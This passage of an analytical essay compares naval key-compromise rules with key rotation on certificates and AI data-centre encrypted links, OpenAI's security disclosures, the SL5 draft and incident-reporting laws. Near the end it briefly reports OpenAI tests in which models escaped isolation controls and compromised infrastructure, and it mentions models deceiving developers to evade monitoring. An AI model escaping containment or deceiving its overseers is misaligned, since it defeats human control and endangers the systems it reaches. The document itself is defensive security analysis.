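However, the limits apply to certificates, not to the keys inside them. Before Heartbleed, up to 53 percent of reissued certificates kept the old private key, often because administrators sent the certificate authority the same request file again. If a company renews every month with the same key, a thief who has copied that key can use it with each new certificate, because certificates are public. The key's cryptoperiod is then as long as the company keeps using it. Automatic renewal solves this only if the software also generates a new key each time, which the new limits do not require.

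### How the military rules compare

The Navy's rules give one command the power to replace a key, set deadlines for reporting and assessing a loss, and require that a lost key be presumed compromised and that a replacement plan exist. Companies have some of these measures.

| Case | Who could withdraw the key or certificate | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Each website's owner, through its certificate authority | Fewer than 13 percent revoked after 23 days |
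| Microsoft | Microsoft | 8 to 11 days after the State Department's call |
| DigiCert | DigiCert | Almost 5 days after it notified customers |
| LiteLLM | LiteLLM | Not done after 136 days |
| EP-3 aircraft, 2001 | Controlling authorities | 15 hours, except 11 days for GPS |

The comparison somewhat favors the military, because the EP-3 crew knew they had lost their keys, while Microsoft had to work out that someone had stolen one. The sample is also biased, because a company that replaces a leaked key within an hour has no reason to publish an account of it, and the Navy classifies its incident reports. DigiCert had to explain its delay in public, where anyone, including competitors, could question it.

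Microsoft and LiteLLM had the clearest authority to replace keys because they controlled their own, but neither did so quickly. On the web, that authority is divided. A site's owner decides when to install a new certificate, but the certificate authority can revoke the old one without the owner's consent, and browser makers can stop trusting a certificate authority that breaks the rules. When DigiCert asked the Chrome team about a delay, the team replied that it could not grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. The rules gave the court no role, but it could still forbid DigiCert to follow them for one customer, whereas a ship's captain cannot get an injunction against an emergency supersession.

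Commercial rules set the stricter formal deadline. A certificate authority with evidence of a stolen key must revoke the certificate within 24 hours, whereas the Navy allows 24 hours to report a loss and another 24 to judge it, before anyone has changed a key. But the commercial deadline starts only when the authority gets the evidence. Certificate owners promise in their contracts to request revocation promptly if they suspect a compromise, though Heartbleed showed that they often don't when no one enforces the promise.

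The two systems differ most in their reserves of keys. A warship has to keep spare editions in its safe, where they can be stolen. A web server needs no such stock because it can generate a new key in less than a second and fetch a certificate for it over the internet. Each site also has its own key, so 6,800 customers could switch one at a time, whereas all 250,000 users of the GPS key had to move to the same new key.

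A company needs to keep a working replacement process ready, along with the staff to run it. Microsoft had stopped using its process for consumer keys two years before it needed it. A company whose servers renew their certificates automatically every month practices most of the procedure each time. That is probably more practice than most cryptonets get, since the Navy only recommends that controlling authorities test their plans. But monthly renewal doesn't test whether an urgent notice gets through, and many of DigiCert's customers failed at that step.

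## Changing keys on encrypted links in AI data centres

Training a large AI model takes thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, and they constantly exchange results. An eavesdropper on the right cables could collect training data or pieces of the model. An encrypted interconnect is a high-speed link between chips, servers or data centres that encrypts this traffic. The equipment replaces the link's key automatically, and on a fast link each key may last only minutes or hours, compared with months for a web certificate.

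Inside a server, GPUs exchange data with one another over NVIDIA's NVLink and with the main processor over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in cards. Network switches connect the servers, and optical fibre connects the buildings. Servers usually exchange training data by RDMA, in which one machine writes directly into another's memory. RDMA has no built-in encryption or authentication, according to *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026), so another layer has to supply them. That layer differs from link to link, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* presents the main protocols as complementary, with none sufficient alone.

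### Between switches: MACsec

MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic one cable at a time. Each switch decrypts a packet when it arrives and encrypts it again for the next cable, so anyone who controls a switch can read the data.

The two ends of a cable share a root key, the connectivity association key. An operator can enter it at both ends, or the equipment can obtain it by logging in to an authentication server. The ends then elect one of themselves as key server (Seaman, 2025, *MKA optimization for group CAs*). The key server makes the traffic key, encrypts it under a key-encryption key that both ends calculate from the root key, and sends it over the cable. *Versatile Quantum-Safe Hybrid Key Exchange and Its Application to MACsec* (2025) describes this hierarchy and proposes a quantum-resistant way to establish the root key.

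A routine change of traffic key takes four steps:

1. The key server makes a new traffic key and sends it to the other end.
2. Both ends load the new key for receiving but keep sending under the old one.
3. Once both can receive under the new key, they start sending under it.
4. Both ends delete the old key after the last packets under it have arrived.

Every packet carries a two-bit association number that the receiver uses to select the key. Nokia notes that a link needs at least two associations to change keys without interrupting traffic.

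MACsec does not set a fixed lifetime for a traffic key. The key server monitors the packet numbers in use and starts a key change before they run out (Seaman, 2017, *MKA pending PN exhaustion*). Operators can also set a timer for key changes on some equipment, including many models in Juniper's *MACSec* listing. According to IP Infusion's *MACsec* page, an operator can also change the key by command, and none of the three methods causes packet loss.

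Replacing the root key takes more work because the operator has to install a new one at both ends. Cisco's *Configuring MACsec Encryption* recommends that the old and new keys overlap by at least 30 seconds. It also tells operators to shut and reopen the port after changing MACsec settings on a live link so that the changes take effect, which interrupts the link.

This arrangement has the same weakness as over-the-air rekeying, because an attacker who steals the root key can decrypt every traffic key recorded from the cable. If the root key stays in place for 90 days, the cryptoperiod T in the exposure formula is 90 days, even if the traffic key changes every two minutes.

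### When the packet numbers run out

Encrypted links in AI data centres mostly use AES-GCM, which encrypts a running counter to produce a stream of key bits, combines the stream with the data, and adds a tag that reveals tampering. Each packet under a given key needs a different number. Reusing a number repeats the stream, which has the same result as loading yesterday's key segment by mistake, and might also let an eavesdropper forge packets.

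In the original version of MACsec, the packet number has 32 bits, so a key can protect 2³² packets, or about 4.3 billion. A 1,500-byte packet takes up about 1,570 bytes on the link once Ethernet framing and MACsec overhead are added. At 400 gigabits (50 billion bytes) per second, a link carries about 32 million of these packets each second and uses up the packet numbers in about 135 seconds.

| Link speed | 1,500-byte packets | Smallest Ethernet packets |
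|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 90 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| 40 Gb/s | 22 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 100 Gb/s | 9 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 400 Gb/s | 135 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 800 Gb/s | 67 seconds | 5 seconds |

The two ends exchange key-agreement messages only about every two seconds, so a key that lasts five seconds leaves almost no time to recover from a lost message. If someone sets a key by hand without the key-agreement protocol, the link stops carrying traffic when the packet numbers run out. Stopping is the safe way to fail, but the operator may take some time to find the cause.

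Extended packet numbering solves the problem by using 64-bit packet numbers. Each packet carries only the lower 32 bits, and the receiver works out the rest from the packets it has already accepted. *The XPN recovery algorithm* (Seaman, 2012) explains how. At 400 Gb/s with 1,500-byte packets, the 64-bit numbers would last about 18,000 years. Cisco recommends extended packet numbering for ports of 40 Gb/s and above.

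### When one key has encrypted too much

With 64-bit numbers, the limit on a key's life comes from the cipher. AES works on 16-byte blocks, and under one key two different inputs never give the same output. The blocks of the key stream therefore never repeat, whereas truly random blocks would eventually do so. The longer an eavesdropper watches without a repeat, the more evidence there is that the stream isn't random. Cryptographers call the attacker's edge in telling the two apart the "advantage". For s blocks under one key it is at most about

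s² / 2¹²⁹

If an operator wants to keep the advantage below 2⁻³², or about one in four billion, s² must stay below 2⁹⁷, which limits s to about 2^48.5, or 4.0 × 10¹⁴ blocks. At 16 bytes each, that is 6.4 million gigabytes, which a fully loaded 400 Gb/s link carries in 127,000 seconds, or about 35 hours.

A longer key doesn't help, because AES uses 16-byte blocks with both 128-bit and 256-bit keys. It does protect better against guessing. An attacker who could run 2⁸⁰ AES operations would have a 2⁻⁴⁸ chance of finding a 128-bit key, and practically no chance of finding a 256-bit one.

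*Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2026), the current draft of the internet standards community's guidance, gives the bound as (s + q + 1)² / 2¹²⁹, where q is the number of packets. With 1,500-byte packets, q is about 1 percent of s, so the 35-hour figure holds. Stricter targets shorten the time sharply.

| Largest acceptable advantage | Data under one key | Time at 400 Gb/s |
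|---|---|---|
| 2⁻³² | 6,400 terabytes | 35 hours |
| 2⁻⁵⁰, an example in the draft | 12 terabytes | 4 minutes |
| 2⁻⁶⁰, the target in TLS 1.3, which secures web connections | 0.39 terabytes | 8 seconds |

However, the draft forbids using this formula for a link that changes keys, because an attacker can try all the keys and needs to succeed against only one. If S is the total number of blocks under all the keys and B is the most under any single key, the bound becomes

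S × B / 2¹²⁷

If a training run fills one 400 Gb/s link for 90 days and the link changes key every 35 hours, the bound for the whole run is about one in 18 million. Keeping the bound below 2⁻³² would require a new key about every nine minutes. MACsec can easily manage this, but an operator who relied on the simpler formula would change keys about 240 times less often than needed.

The stricter figure is probably too cautious. Günther and colleagues say that a higher advantage may be acceptable across many keys, since the attacker can't choose which one to break. Their formula also assumes that the protocol masks its packet numbers with a secret random value. Original MACsec doesn't, so the formula is only a rough guide for it. An attacker who succeeds also learns only that the traffic isn't random, which is much less than being able to read it. The chance of an employee or intruder stealing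 a key is surely much higher than one in 18 million.

### Between sites: IPsec

IPsec encrypts traffic between two gateways, such as those at the edges of two data centres. The proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), meant to protect AI models from the most capable attackers, would require dedicated encryptors at the boundary of each facility and encryption on all connections between AI chips.

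The gateways at each end of a link make the traffic keys together through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, and each proves its identity with a certificate or a pre-shared key. The protocol for this, IKE, does not negotiate how long the keys last, so each gateway enforces its own limit on time or data. Time limits are commonly measured in hours. To change keys, the gateways set up a new pair, one key for each direction, and then delete the old pair. Each packet identifies its key, so the receiver can still decrypt packets already in transit. An operator can force a change by telling a gateway to renegotiate. If an attacker has the old keys, deleting them first ends their use sooner, but traffic stops until the new ones are ready.

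IPsec therefore has forward secrecy if its Diffie–Hellman exchange uses an algorithm unaffected by the December 2026 warning, but MACsec with a long-lived root key lacks forward secrecy.

### Inside the cluster: PSP

Keeping a separate key for every connection works well between two gateways but badly among thousands of servers. If 10,000 servers each exchange data with all the others, every server needs at least 9,999 keys for sending and 9,999 for receiving, and more if separate jobs use separate keys. The IETF's *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft extension to IPsec, describes how storing so many keys strains the memory of network cards and proposes a remedy similar to Google's PSP.

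In PSP, each network card holds one secret device key, which the original specification calls the master key. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* page, the card calculates the receiving key for each connection from the device key and information in the packet, so it doesn't have to store any receiving keys. The sender must store the key it uses, which it gets from the receiver over a separate secure channel.

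A connection's key lasts until the operator's software rotates the device key. Linux has a command for this and keeps the previous device key usable after one rotation, so connections have time to switch to new keys. An operator who suspects that someone has stolen a device key therefore has to rotate it twice. After the first rotation, the thief can still read any connection that hasn't moved to a new key. The second rotation disables the old key, which also cuts off any legitimate connections still using it.

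### One key for a whole job: Ultra Ethernet

Ultra Ethernet is a version of Ethernet for AI and scientific computing, developed by the Ultra Ethernet Consortium under the Linux Foundation. The *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (28 January 2026) has a chapter on a security layer, with sections on key lifetimes and on rejecting packets by epoch, presumably to block packets that use old keys.

*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) describes how the layer groups communicating servers into a secure domain, where they all hold the same domain key, much like a cryptonet. A management entity updates the key and decides which servers belong, as a controlling authority does for a radio net. In the mode for distributed computing, each card runs the domain key and an address, such as the sender's, through a one-way function to get a separate key for that sender.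 This lets a large group communicate without storing millions of keys.

The designers measure a key's life in packets, not hours. Each key change introduces a new domain key and a new association number. Each receiver holds several keys for the domain at once so it can still decrypt packets encrypted under the old one. The operator can force a change by having the management entity issue a new domain key.

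Someone who steals a single sender's derived key can't use it to work out the domain key. But every server in the domain holds the domain key, so a thief who extracts it from one server can read all of the domain's traffic, just as the burglar who stole one ship's key could read the whole net's traffic. The management entity then has to send a new key to every server except the compromised one, over a channel the thief can't read.

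### Inside the server: PCIe and NVLink

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode protects data while GPUs process it. It can hide a model from the company that runs the servers, or from someone who has tapped the wires inside them.

When a protected virtual machine starts, the NVIDIA driver on the main processor and the firmware in the GPU agree on a key by Diffie–Hellman (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation, a check of signed evidence that the hardware and software are genuine (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent analysis, traces all the GPU's session keys to one master secret from that first exchange.

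The keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. NVIDIA's documents conflict on whether the keys are replaced before then. In an August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that the software replaces keys automatically and lets users adjust the policy. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* express that policy as a maximum attacker advantage, the same quantity as in the AES-GCM formula. But in release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025) listed key rotation as unsupported on Blackwell when a virtual machine uses a single GPU, and on Hopper servers with eight GPUs in one virtual machine. The white paper probably describes the design, while the release notes describe what the software could do at the time. NVIDIA had also released confidential computing for Hopper in 2024 without any key rotation.

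In the eight-GPU Hopper mode, the only way to get new keys is to terminate the virtual machine and relaunch it. If the counter that makes each message unique runs out first, the application crashes. NVIDIA describes the counter as a 96-bit field, which would last trillions of years even at a billion messages a second. Since NVIDIA warns that it can run out, the part that counts messages must be much smaller.

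That Hopper mode leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs have hardware to encrypt it, but the software arrived later. A user in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* couldn't find public documentation of the feature and later reported it working on servers with eight GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page, the Vera Rubin generation extends the protection to 72 GPUs.

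NVIDIA's public material gives much less detail about how keys change on NVLink than on PCIe, and the details matter at these speeds. If one key covered everything a Blackwell GPU sends over NVLink, about 900 gigabytes a second, it would reach the 2⁻³² limit in about two hours. If each of the GPU's 18 NVLink connections had its own key, each key would reach the limit in about 35 hours, as on a 400 Gb/s Ethernet link.

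### What the encryption costs

The best measurements cover the GPU servers. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* compares a large language model's throughput on an eight-GPU Blackwell server with confidential computing on and off, using a 2026 driver. Turning it on reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on request length and how many requests ran at once.

Only two of the article's 14 test settings reached its headline figure of 98 percent of normal performance, and the average loss was just under 4 percent. NVIDIA ran both tests inside a virtual machine, so the figures leave out any slowdown from the virtual machine itself. The tests covered answering requests, not training, which depends more heavily on traffic between GPUs.

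MACsec adds about 32 bytes to each packet, which is roughly 2 percent for 1,500-byte packets and less than 1 percent for 4,096-byte ones. IP Infusion promises no packet loss, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product. There seem to be no public measurements of how long a key change takes on a working AI cluster or how much it slows the job.

### Stolen session keys and stolen roots

All of these systems except some of NVIDIA's modes can replace a traffic key quickly and without dropping packets. This limits what a stolen traffic key exposes, but even a short-lived key can expose a lot of data. At 400 Gb/s, a 32-bit packet number lasts 135 seconds, in which the link carries about 6.4 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each is one terabyte, so a thief with a single traffic key could capture a complete copy if the model crossed the link in that time.

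Automatic rekeying doesn't help if a thief has whatever the new keys depend on. An operator who responds to the theft of a MACsec root key by changing only the traffic key makes the same mistake as a headquarters that sends new keys by radio under a stolen key-encryption key.

| What the thief has | What it allows | What the operator must replace |
|---|---|---|
| One traffic key | Reading one link or connection until the next change | That key |
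| MACsec root key | Reading recorded and future traffic on the link, or joining it | The root key on every device that shares it |
| IPsec gateway's long-term key | Impersonating the gateway | The key, and every other gateway's trust in the old one |
| PSP device key | Reading what that card receives under the key, including recordings | The device key, by rotating twice |
| Ultra Ethernet domain key | Reading and forging the domain's traffic | The domain key on every member |
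| GPU's built-in identity key | Passing off a fake GPU as genuine | The chip |
| Control of the key server or management system | Reading or choosing the keys it issues | The system's own credentials first, then every key it issued |

If the operator issues new keys before removing an intruder from the system that distributes them, the intruder gets the new keys too. The same problem can arise on a single cable, because anyone who has a MACsec root key can take part in key agreement and might win the election for key server.

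The GPU's identity key is the hardest to replace. NVIDIA fuses it into the chip during manufacture and never exposes it to software, which makes it hard to steal but impossible to change. If an attacker extracted one, a fake GPU could pass attestation and receive the keys that decrypt a model. The operator would have to withdraw the chip, and the attestation service would have to reject its identity, much as military equipment rejects a key on the compromised key list. NVIDIA recommends regular attestation but says it usually happens only once, at startup, so a device that has already passed could stay connected until someone checks it again.

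### Stopping a synchronised job

In most large training runs, every GPU waits for results from the others after each step, so the whole job stops if one server drops out. Overlapping keys let an operator change a MACsec root key, a PSP device key or an Ultra Ethernet domain key while the job continues. But some NVIDIA modes require the operator to restart virtual machines even for new session keys, which means saving the job's state, shutting everything down, starting it again, repeating attestation and reloading the state.

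Suppose a job uses 50,000 GPUs that cost $3 an hour each, and a planned restart takes 30 minutes. The stop wastes 25,000 GPU-hours, or $75,000. If the job crashes because a counter has run out, it also loses the work since its last save. With hourly saves, that is another 30 minutes on average, which doubles the cost to $150,000. Restarting the servers one at a time would take 43 days, assuming 6,250 servers with eight GPUs each and a ten-minute delay to the job for each restart.

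These sums are small compared with the value of a frontier model. If a leak would cost the developer $100 million, the rule for replacing a doubtful key, p > C/L, justifies a $75,000 restart once the chance of theft exceeds 0.075 percent. The better reasons to hesitate are that some of the 50,000 GPUs may not restart cleanly and that staff may not know which root keys to change.

The overlap between old and new keys that makes routine changes easy also has to end sooner in an emergency. Cisco's 30 seconds is a sensible minimum when no key has been stolen, but in that time a 400 Gb/s link can carry another 1.5 terabytes under the old key. If an operator kept using a stolen key for the 24 hours that the Navy allows for a first report, the link could carry 4,300 terabytes under it.

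## What frontier AI developers disclose about key rotation and compromise

Most links in an AI data centre can switch to a new traffic key without dropping a packet. After a theft, this helps only if somebody notices, works out which root keys the thief could have reached, and has the authority to replace them. Those steps depend on the developer's procedures. OpenAI is a useful case because it has published a description of its security practices and an account of a real emergency rotation. Its practices may differ a good deal from those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, or of the cloud companies that run many of the links.

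### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in storage and in transit, logs access to them, and requires more than one person's approval.

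The same month, malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers through TanStack, a family of open-source web programming libraries, and the company had to replace a large set of credentials. It described the episode in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The table compares both documents with the Navy's rules.

| Function | U.S. Navy | OpenAI's framework | OpenAI in May 2026 |
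|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum key life | A cryptoperiod for almost every key | No figure | No figure |
| Duty to report | 24 to 72 hours from discovery | Reports to authorities within legal deadlines | Public account on 13 May |
| Decision-maker | Controlling authority or NSA | Response teams | Not named |
| Presumption of compromise | Lost key counts as compromised | No rule for keys | Replaced every credential in the affected code repositories |
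| Time to replace | The net's plan must estimate the worst case | No figure | About two days at most for credentials, a month for the macOS certificate |
| Tested plan | Plan required, test recommended | Tests of security controls, no mention of key changes | Not mentioned |
| Review of exposure | Traffic review when warranted | Investigation of each incident's scope and impact | Checked software signed with the old certificates |

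The gaps in the framework are weak evidence about what OpenAI does. OpenAI lists ISO 27001 certification among its assurances, and that standard's controls include rules for managing cryptographic keys, so the company almost certainly has written rules. A document about catastrophic risk also would not normally specify how long a switch's root key lasts. OpenAI might argue that publishing such details helps attackers, but the Navy publishes its reporting deadlines and its limits on extending a key's use, and relies on keeping the keys themselves secret.

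The more important gap is that OpenAI's framework does not identify who could order a root key replaced if that meant stopping a training run. The framework describes the company's response plan for AI safety incidents over two pages, but gives one sentence to its separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, which would presumably cover a stolen link key. The people in charge of the run would have good reasons to wait, much like a commander in the middle of an operation, so they probably shouldn't make the decision alone.

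The framework lists employees, users, regulators and the press among those who may raise an AI safety incident. Unlike the Navy's rules, it mentions neither a deadline for staff to report nor protection for someone who reports their own mistake. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

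OpenAI lists red teaming, penetration tests, vulnerability scans and outside audits as its security testing. These are meant to find ways into a system and would not normally show whether staff could replace the root keys on several thousand devices overnight.

### The TanStack rotation

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, according to TechNadu's *OpenAI Addresses TanStack NPM Supply-Chain Attack Impact*. The malware searched infected computers for passwords and keys, including credentials for Amazon's and Google's clouds, tokens for Vault (a program that stores an organisation's secrets), and the private keys that administrators use to log in to servers.

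OpenAI said the attacker took "only limited credential material" from some of its internal code repositories. It found no sign that anyone had reached its production systems. It did not say what kind of credentials were taken, and its post does not mention link keys. Such credentials could matter for encrypted links if they gave access to the system that distributes the link keys.

OpenAI replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories, though it had confirmed the theft of only some. This is close to the Navy's presumption that a lost key is compromised. OpenAI also isolated the affected machines and accounts, ended user sessions, temporarily restricted the release of new code and hired an outside forensics firm. On 13 May it described the credentials as already replaced, so replacing them took at most about two days from the attack. LiteLLM, by contrast, left a leaked master key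 working for 136 days.

OpenAI took longer to replace the certificates it uses to sign its apps, which were also in the affected repositories. These certificates let a computer check that a program comes from OpenAI, so someone who stole the signing keys could pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI's post doesn't make clear whether the attacker copied the keys, and OpenAI described the replacement as a precaution.

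OpenAI planned to revoke the macOS certificate on 12 June, 30 days after the announcement, because revoking it immediately might have stopped users from installing or opening its existing apps. Meanwhile, it worked with Apple to block notarisation under the old certificate. Notarisation is Apple's check of an app, and macOS blocks apps that lack it unless the user overrides the warning. OpenAI also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

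OpenAI's arrangement was a sensible version of a hazardous condition notice. The old certificate stayed valid, but a thief could do much less with it. A month would be far too long to leave a stolen traffic key valid, because its use can't be restricted in this way. The arrangement also applied only to Apple's systems. OpenAI was replacing its Windows certificate too, but the post gives no date for revoking the old one, and notarisation doesn't protect Windows users.

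OpenAI then reviewed everything notarised under the old certificates and found no software it had not signed itself. This resembles a traffic review but is much easier to do well, because notarising an app leaves a record with Apple. An eavesdropper with a stolen link key leaves no record, so reviewers have to assume that all traffic encrypted with that key was read.

The attack also got through a gap that OpenAI was already closing. After an earlier incident involving Axios, another JavaScript library, the company had begun configuring its computers to refuse newly published packages, but the two infected computers had not yet received the change. A phased rollout has the same weakness as an emergency order on a large net, because an attacker can exploit any computer that the change has not reached.

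### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI has published a response time for a different kind of emergency. Its *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system connects to every research workload in which a model generates output, including output used in training. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other parts of its infrastructure fail, and if Control Room itself fails, the models also halt.

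The monitoring that feeds such decisions also defaults to stopping a run if automated checks flag it as suspicious and staff cannot clear the flag within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the runs it monitors. So for a misbehaving model, the company has a deadline, a central means of acting on it and a presumption that doubtful cases are bad, as the Navy's rules do for a missing canister.

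The 35 seconds can't be used as a rekeying time, because halting a job doesn't change any keys. A thief can still decrypt recorded traffic, and can also read new traffic if the job restarts under the same root key. A 400 Gb/s link carries 1.75 terabytes in 35 seconds, more than the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. The 35 seconds is also measured from the decision to halt, so in the exposure formula it is part of R and excludes the detection delay D, which is likely to be much longer for a key theft.

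Control Room might still speed up an emergency key change. An operator that has already stopped the job can delete the old key immediately, without a period in which both the old and new keys work. A developer could measure the time from a decision to replace a root key until the last device rejects the old one. Publishing that figure would help a thief very little.

### What outside standards ask

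In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a research institute, set out five security levels for AI developers, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop. These range from amateurs at Level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at Level 5 (SL5). IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would make SL5 available to American companies if it became strategically important.

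The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, sets out requirements for the top level. The non-profit task force that wrote it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions but notes that they don't necessarily endorse the whole text.

For links between sites, the draft requires traffic to be encrypted at least twice, by encryptors in series from different suppliers. This mainly protects against a flaw in one supplier's product, but it also helps against key theft. If a thief has the outer keys for days 1 to 30 and the inner keys for days 25 to 60, he can read only the traffic from days 25 to 30. An operator who discovers the theft of one layer's keys can replace them while the other layer still protects the traffic. The benefit mostly disappears if the same administrators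 or the same management system control both sets of keys.

The draft also covers the recording of encrypted traffic, which an attacker could later decrypt with a stolen key. Traffic leaving the secure area that holds the most sensitive models must run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted. Government rules for classified facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic.

Two people must authorise sensitive actions involving the models or the keys that protect them, if possible by splitting a secret so that neither can act alone. Walker would have found this harder to get around than a safe. It could also slow the response to an emergency, since somebody has to find two authorised people, even at night. A reasonable compromise would let one person stop a link but require two to issue its new key.

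The draft puts a physical cap on how fast data can leave an area that holds model weights, and any transfer that would exceed the cap has to travel on encrypted storage devices instead of the network. If the cap were 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to leave over the network, compared with 20 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. Sending a model on a drive by courier also has an advantage it shares with couriered key tape, which is that the recipient notices if it doesn't arrive.

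The draft's communications section sets no maximum key life and no time limit for an emergency key change. The draft is a partial supplement to NIST's general catalogue of security controls and lets each organisation set many values, so those figures may come from elsewhere or from a later version. The task force also lists as an open question whether even several encryptors can protect a long-distance link from a state attacker. If they can't, training one model across distant sites might become impractical.

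### Whether a stolen link key must be reported

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), these include unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A stolen link key alone meets none of these conditions. Even if a thief used the key to copy a whole model, the developer apparently would not have to report it to the state under this law until someone was hurt.

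New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies much less time, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out. But it too covers access to weights only when the access causes harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | U.S. Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
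| What triggers a report | Access to weights that results in death or bodily injury | Access to weights that causes harm | Anything that may endanger a key |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | 24 to 72 hours from discovery |
| If lives are in imminent danger | Faster | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Stolen key alone | No | No | Yes |

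An earlier version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, was broader. It counted theft of model weights as a safety incident even if no one was hurt, as long as the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". It also counted the critical failure of a technical control. The theft of a root key for a link that carried model weights might well have qualified. Lawmakers replaced that text in 2026.

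The final New York law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. So a model that obtained a link key by deception might trigger a report, while a foreign spy who stole the same key would not. That seems backwards if the worry is a hostile state running the model, though lawmakers were probably thinking more about loss of control.

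The EU's code of practice, as published in July 2025, asks the companies that sign it to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days. This would cover a stolen link key only if the company judged the breach serious.

The theft might also trigger data-breach laws if the link carried customers' personal data. The COMSEC incident rules would apply directly to a developer that handled classified work on a link with NSA-supplied keys.

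Outsiders will learn little from the state reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot get incident reports through records requests in California. The governor and legislators can see them, but companies may have trade secrets removed. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a summary from 2027. New York's financial regulator, which receives that state's reports, will publish an annual summary from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also passed a bill that sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and requires an annual outside audit of safeguards, according to CPO Magazine. An auditor might notice that a root key is four years old, which an incident report would not reveal.

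### Do developers need the military's rules?

One argument for strict rules is the capability of the attackers who might steal a frontier model. The SL5 draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars, which is well beyond the Walker ring. The loss would also be permanent, because nobody can recall a copied model the way a navy can reroute a convoy after its messages leak. RAND warns that stolen weights would give an attacker a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them.

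IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that weights are terabytes in size, so nobody can memorise them and moving them out unnoticed is hard. Their size helps against an intruder inside the building, but less against someone tapping the fibre between two sites, because the developer sends the data out itself and the thief only has to record it.

Stealing one complete copy of a model causes most of the loss, so a fast response after the theft protects less than it would on a ship's radio net. A short key life protects more. Suppose a developer sends a one-terabyte copy of its model to another site every hour, over a 400 Gb/s link that is otherwise busy. Each copy takes 20 seconds. If the link changes keys every 135 seconds and a thief gets one traffic key at random, there is about a 3 percent chance that the key covers a complete copy. With hourly keys, the chance is over 99 percent.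 Limiting only the life of traffic keys would not stop a thief who has a MACsec root key.

A developer's own models may also steal its keys. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes internal tests in which its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that takes over a machine can often read the keys stored on it. Under the Navy's presumption, the developer would replace every key the agent could have reached, even if the logs showed no sign that it had looked for any.

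Much of the military regime deals with problems that AI developers don't have. A developer has far fewer sites than the Navy has ships and, like the owner of a web server, needs no couriers or reserve editions. The Navy needs a controlling authority partly because the stations on one net may belong to many different commands, whereas if a company runs its own network, a single security team can reach every switch remotely.

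Link keys may not be an attacker's easiest target. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that a data centre's perimeter defences are less useful when most traffic moves within the training cluster. It also identifies gaps in the management plane, the systems through which administrators control servers remotely. An intruder there might copy the weights straight from a server without needing a link key. Central control would let a developer rekey quickly, but it would also let a thief take everything from one place.

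Central control also does not guarantee a quick response, as the Microsoft and LiteLLM cases showed. Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies. If the cloud company holds the root keys, the developer may be unable to replace them itself and may not hear of a theft unless its contract requires the cloud company to report it.

I think the arguments against the full regime are mostly right, but they don't apply to its cheapest parts: a written limit on how long a root key can be used, a named person who can order a key change without asking the team whose run would stop, and regular drills. On the earlier assumptions, restarting a 50,000-GPU job costs about $75,000, so a full quarterly drill would cost about $300,000 a year. Most of the links could change keys without a restart, which would make the drill cheaper.
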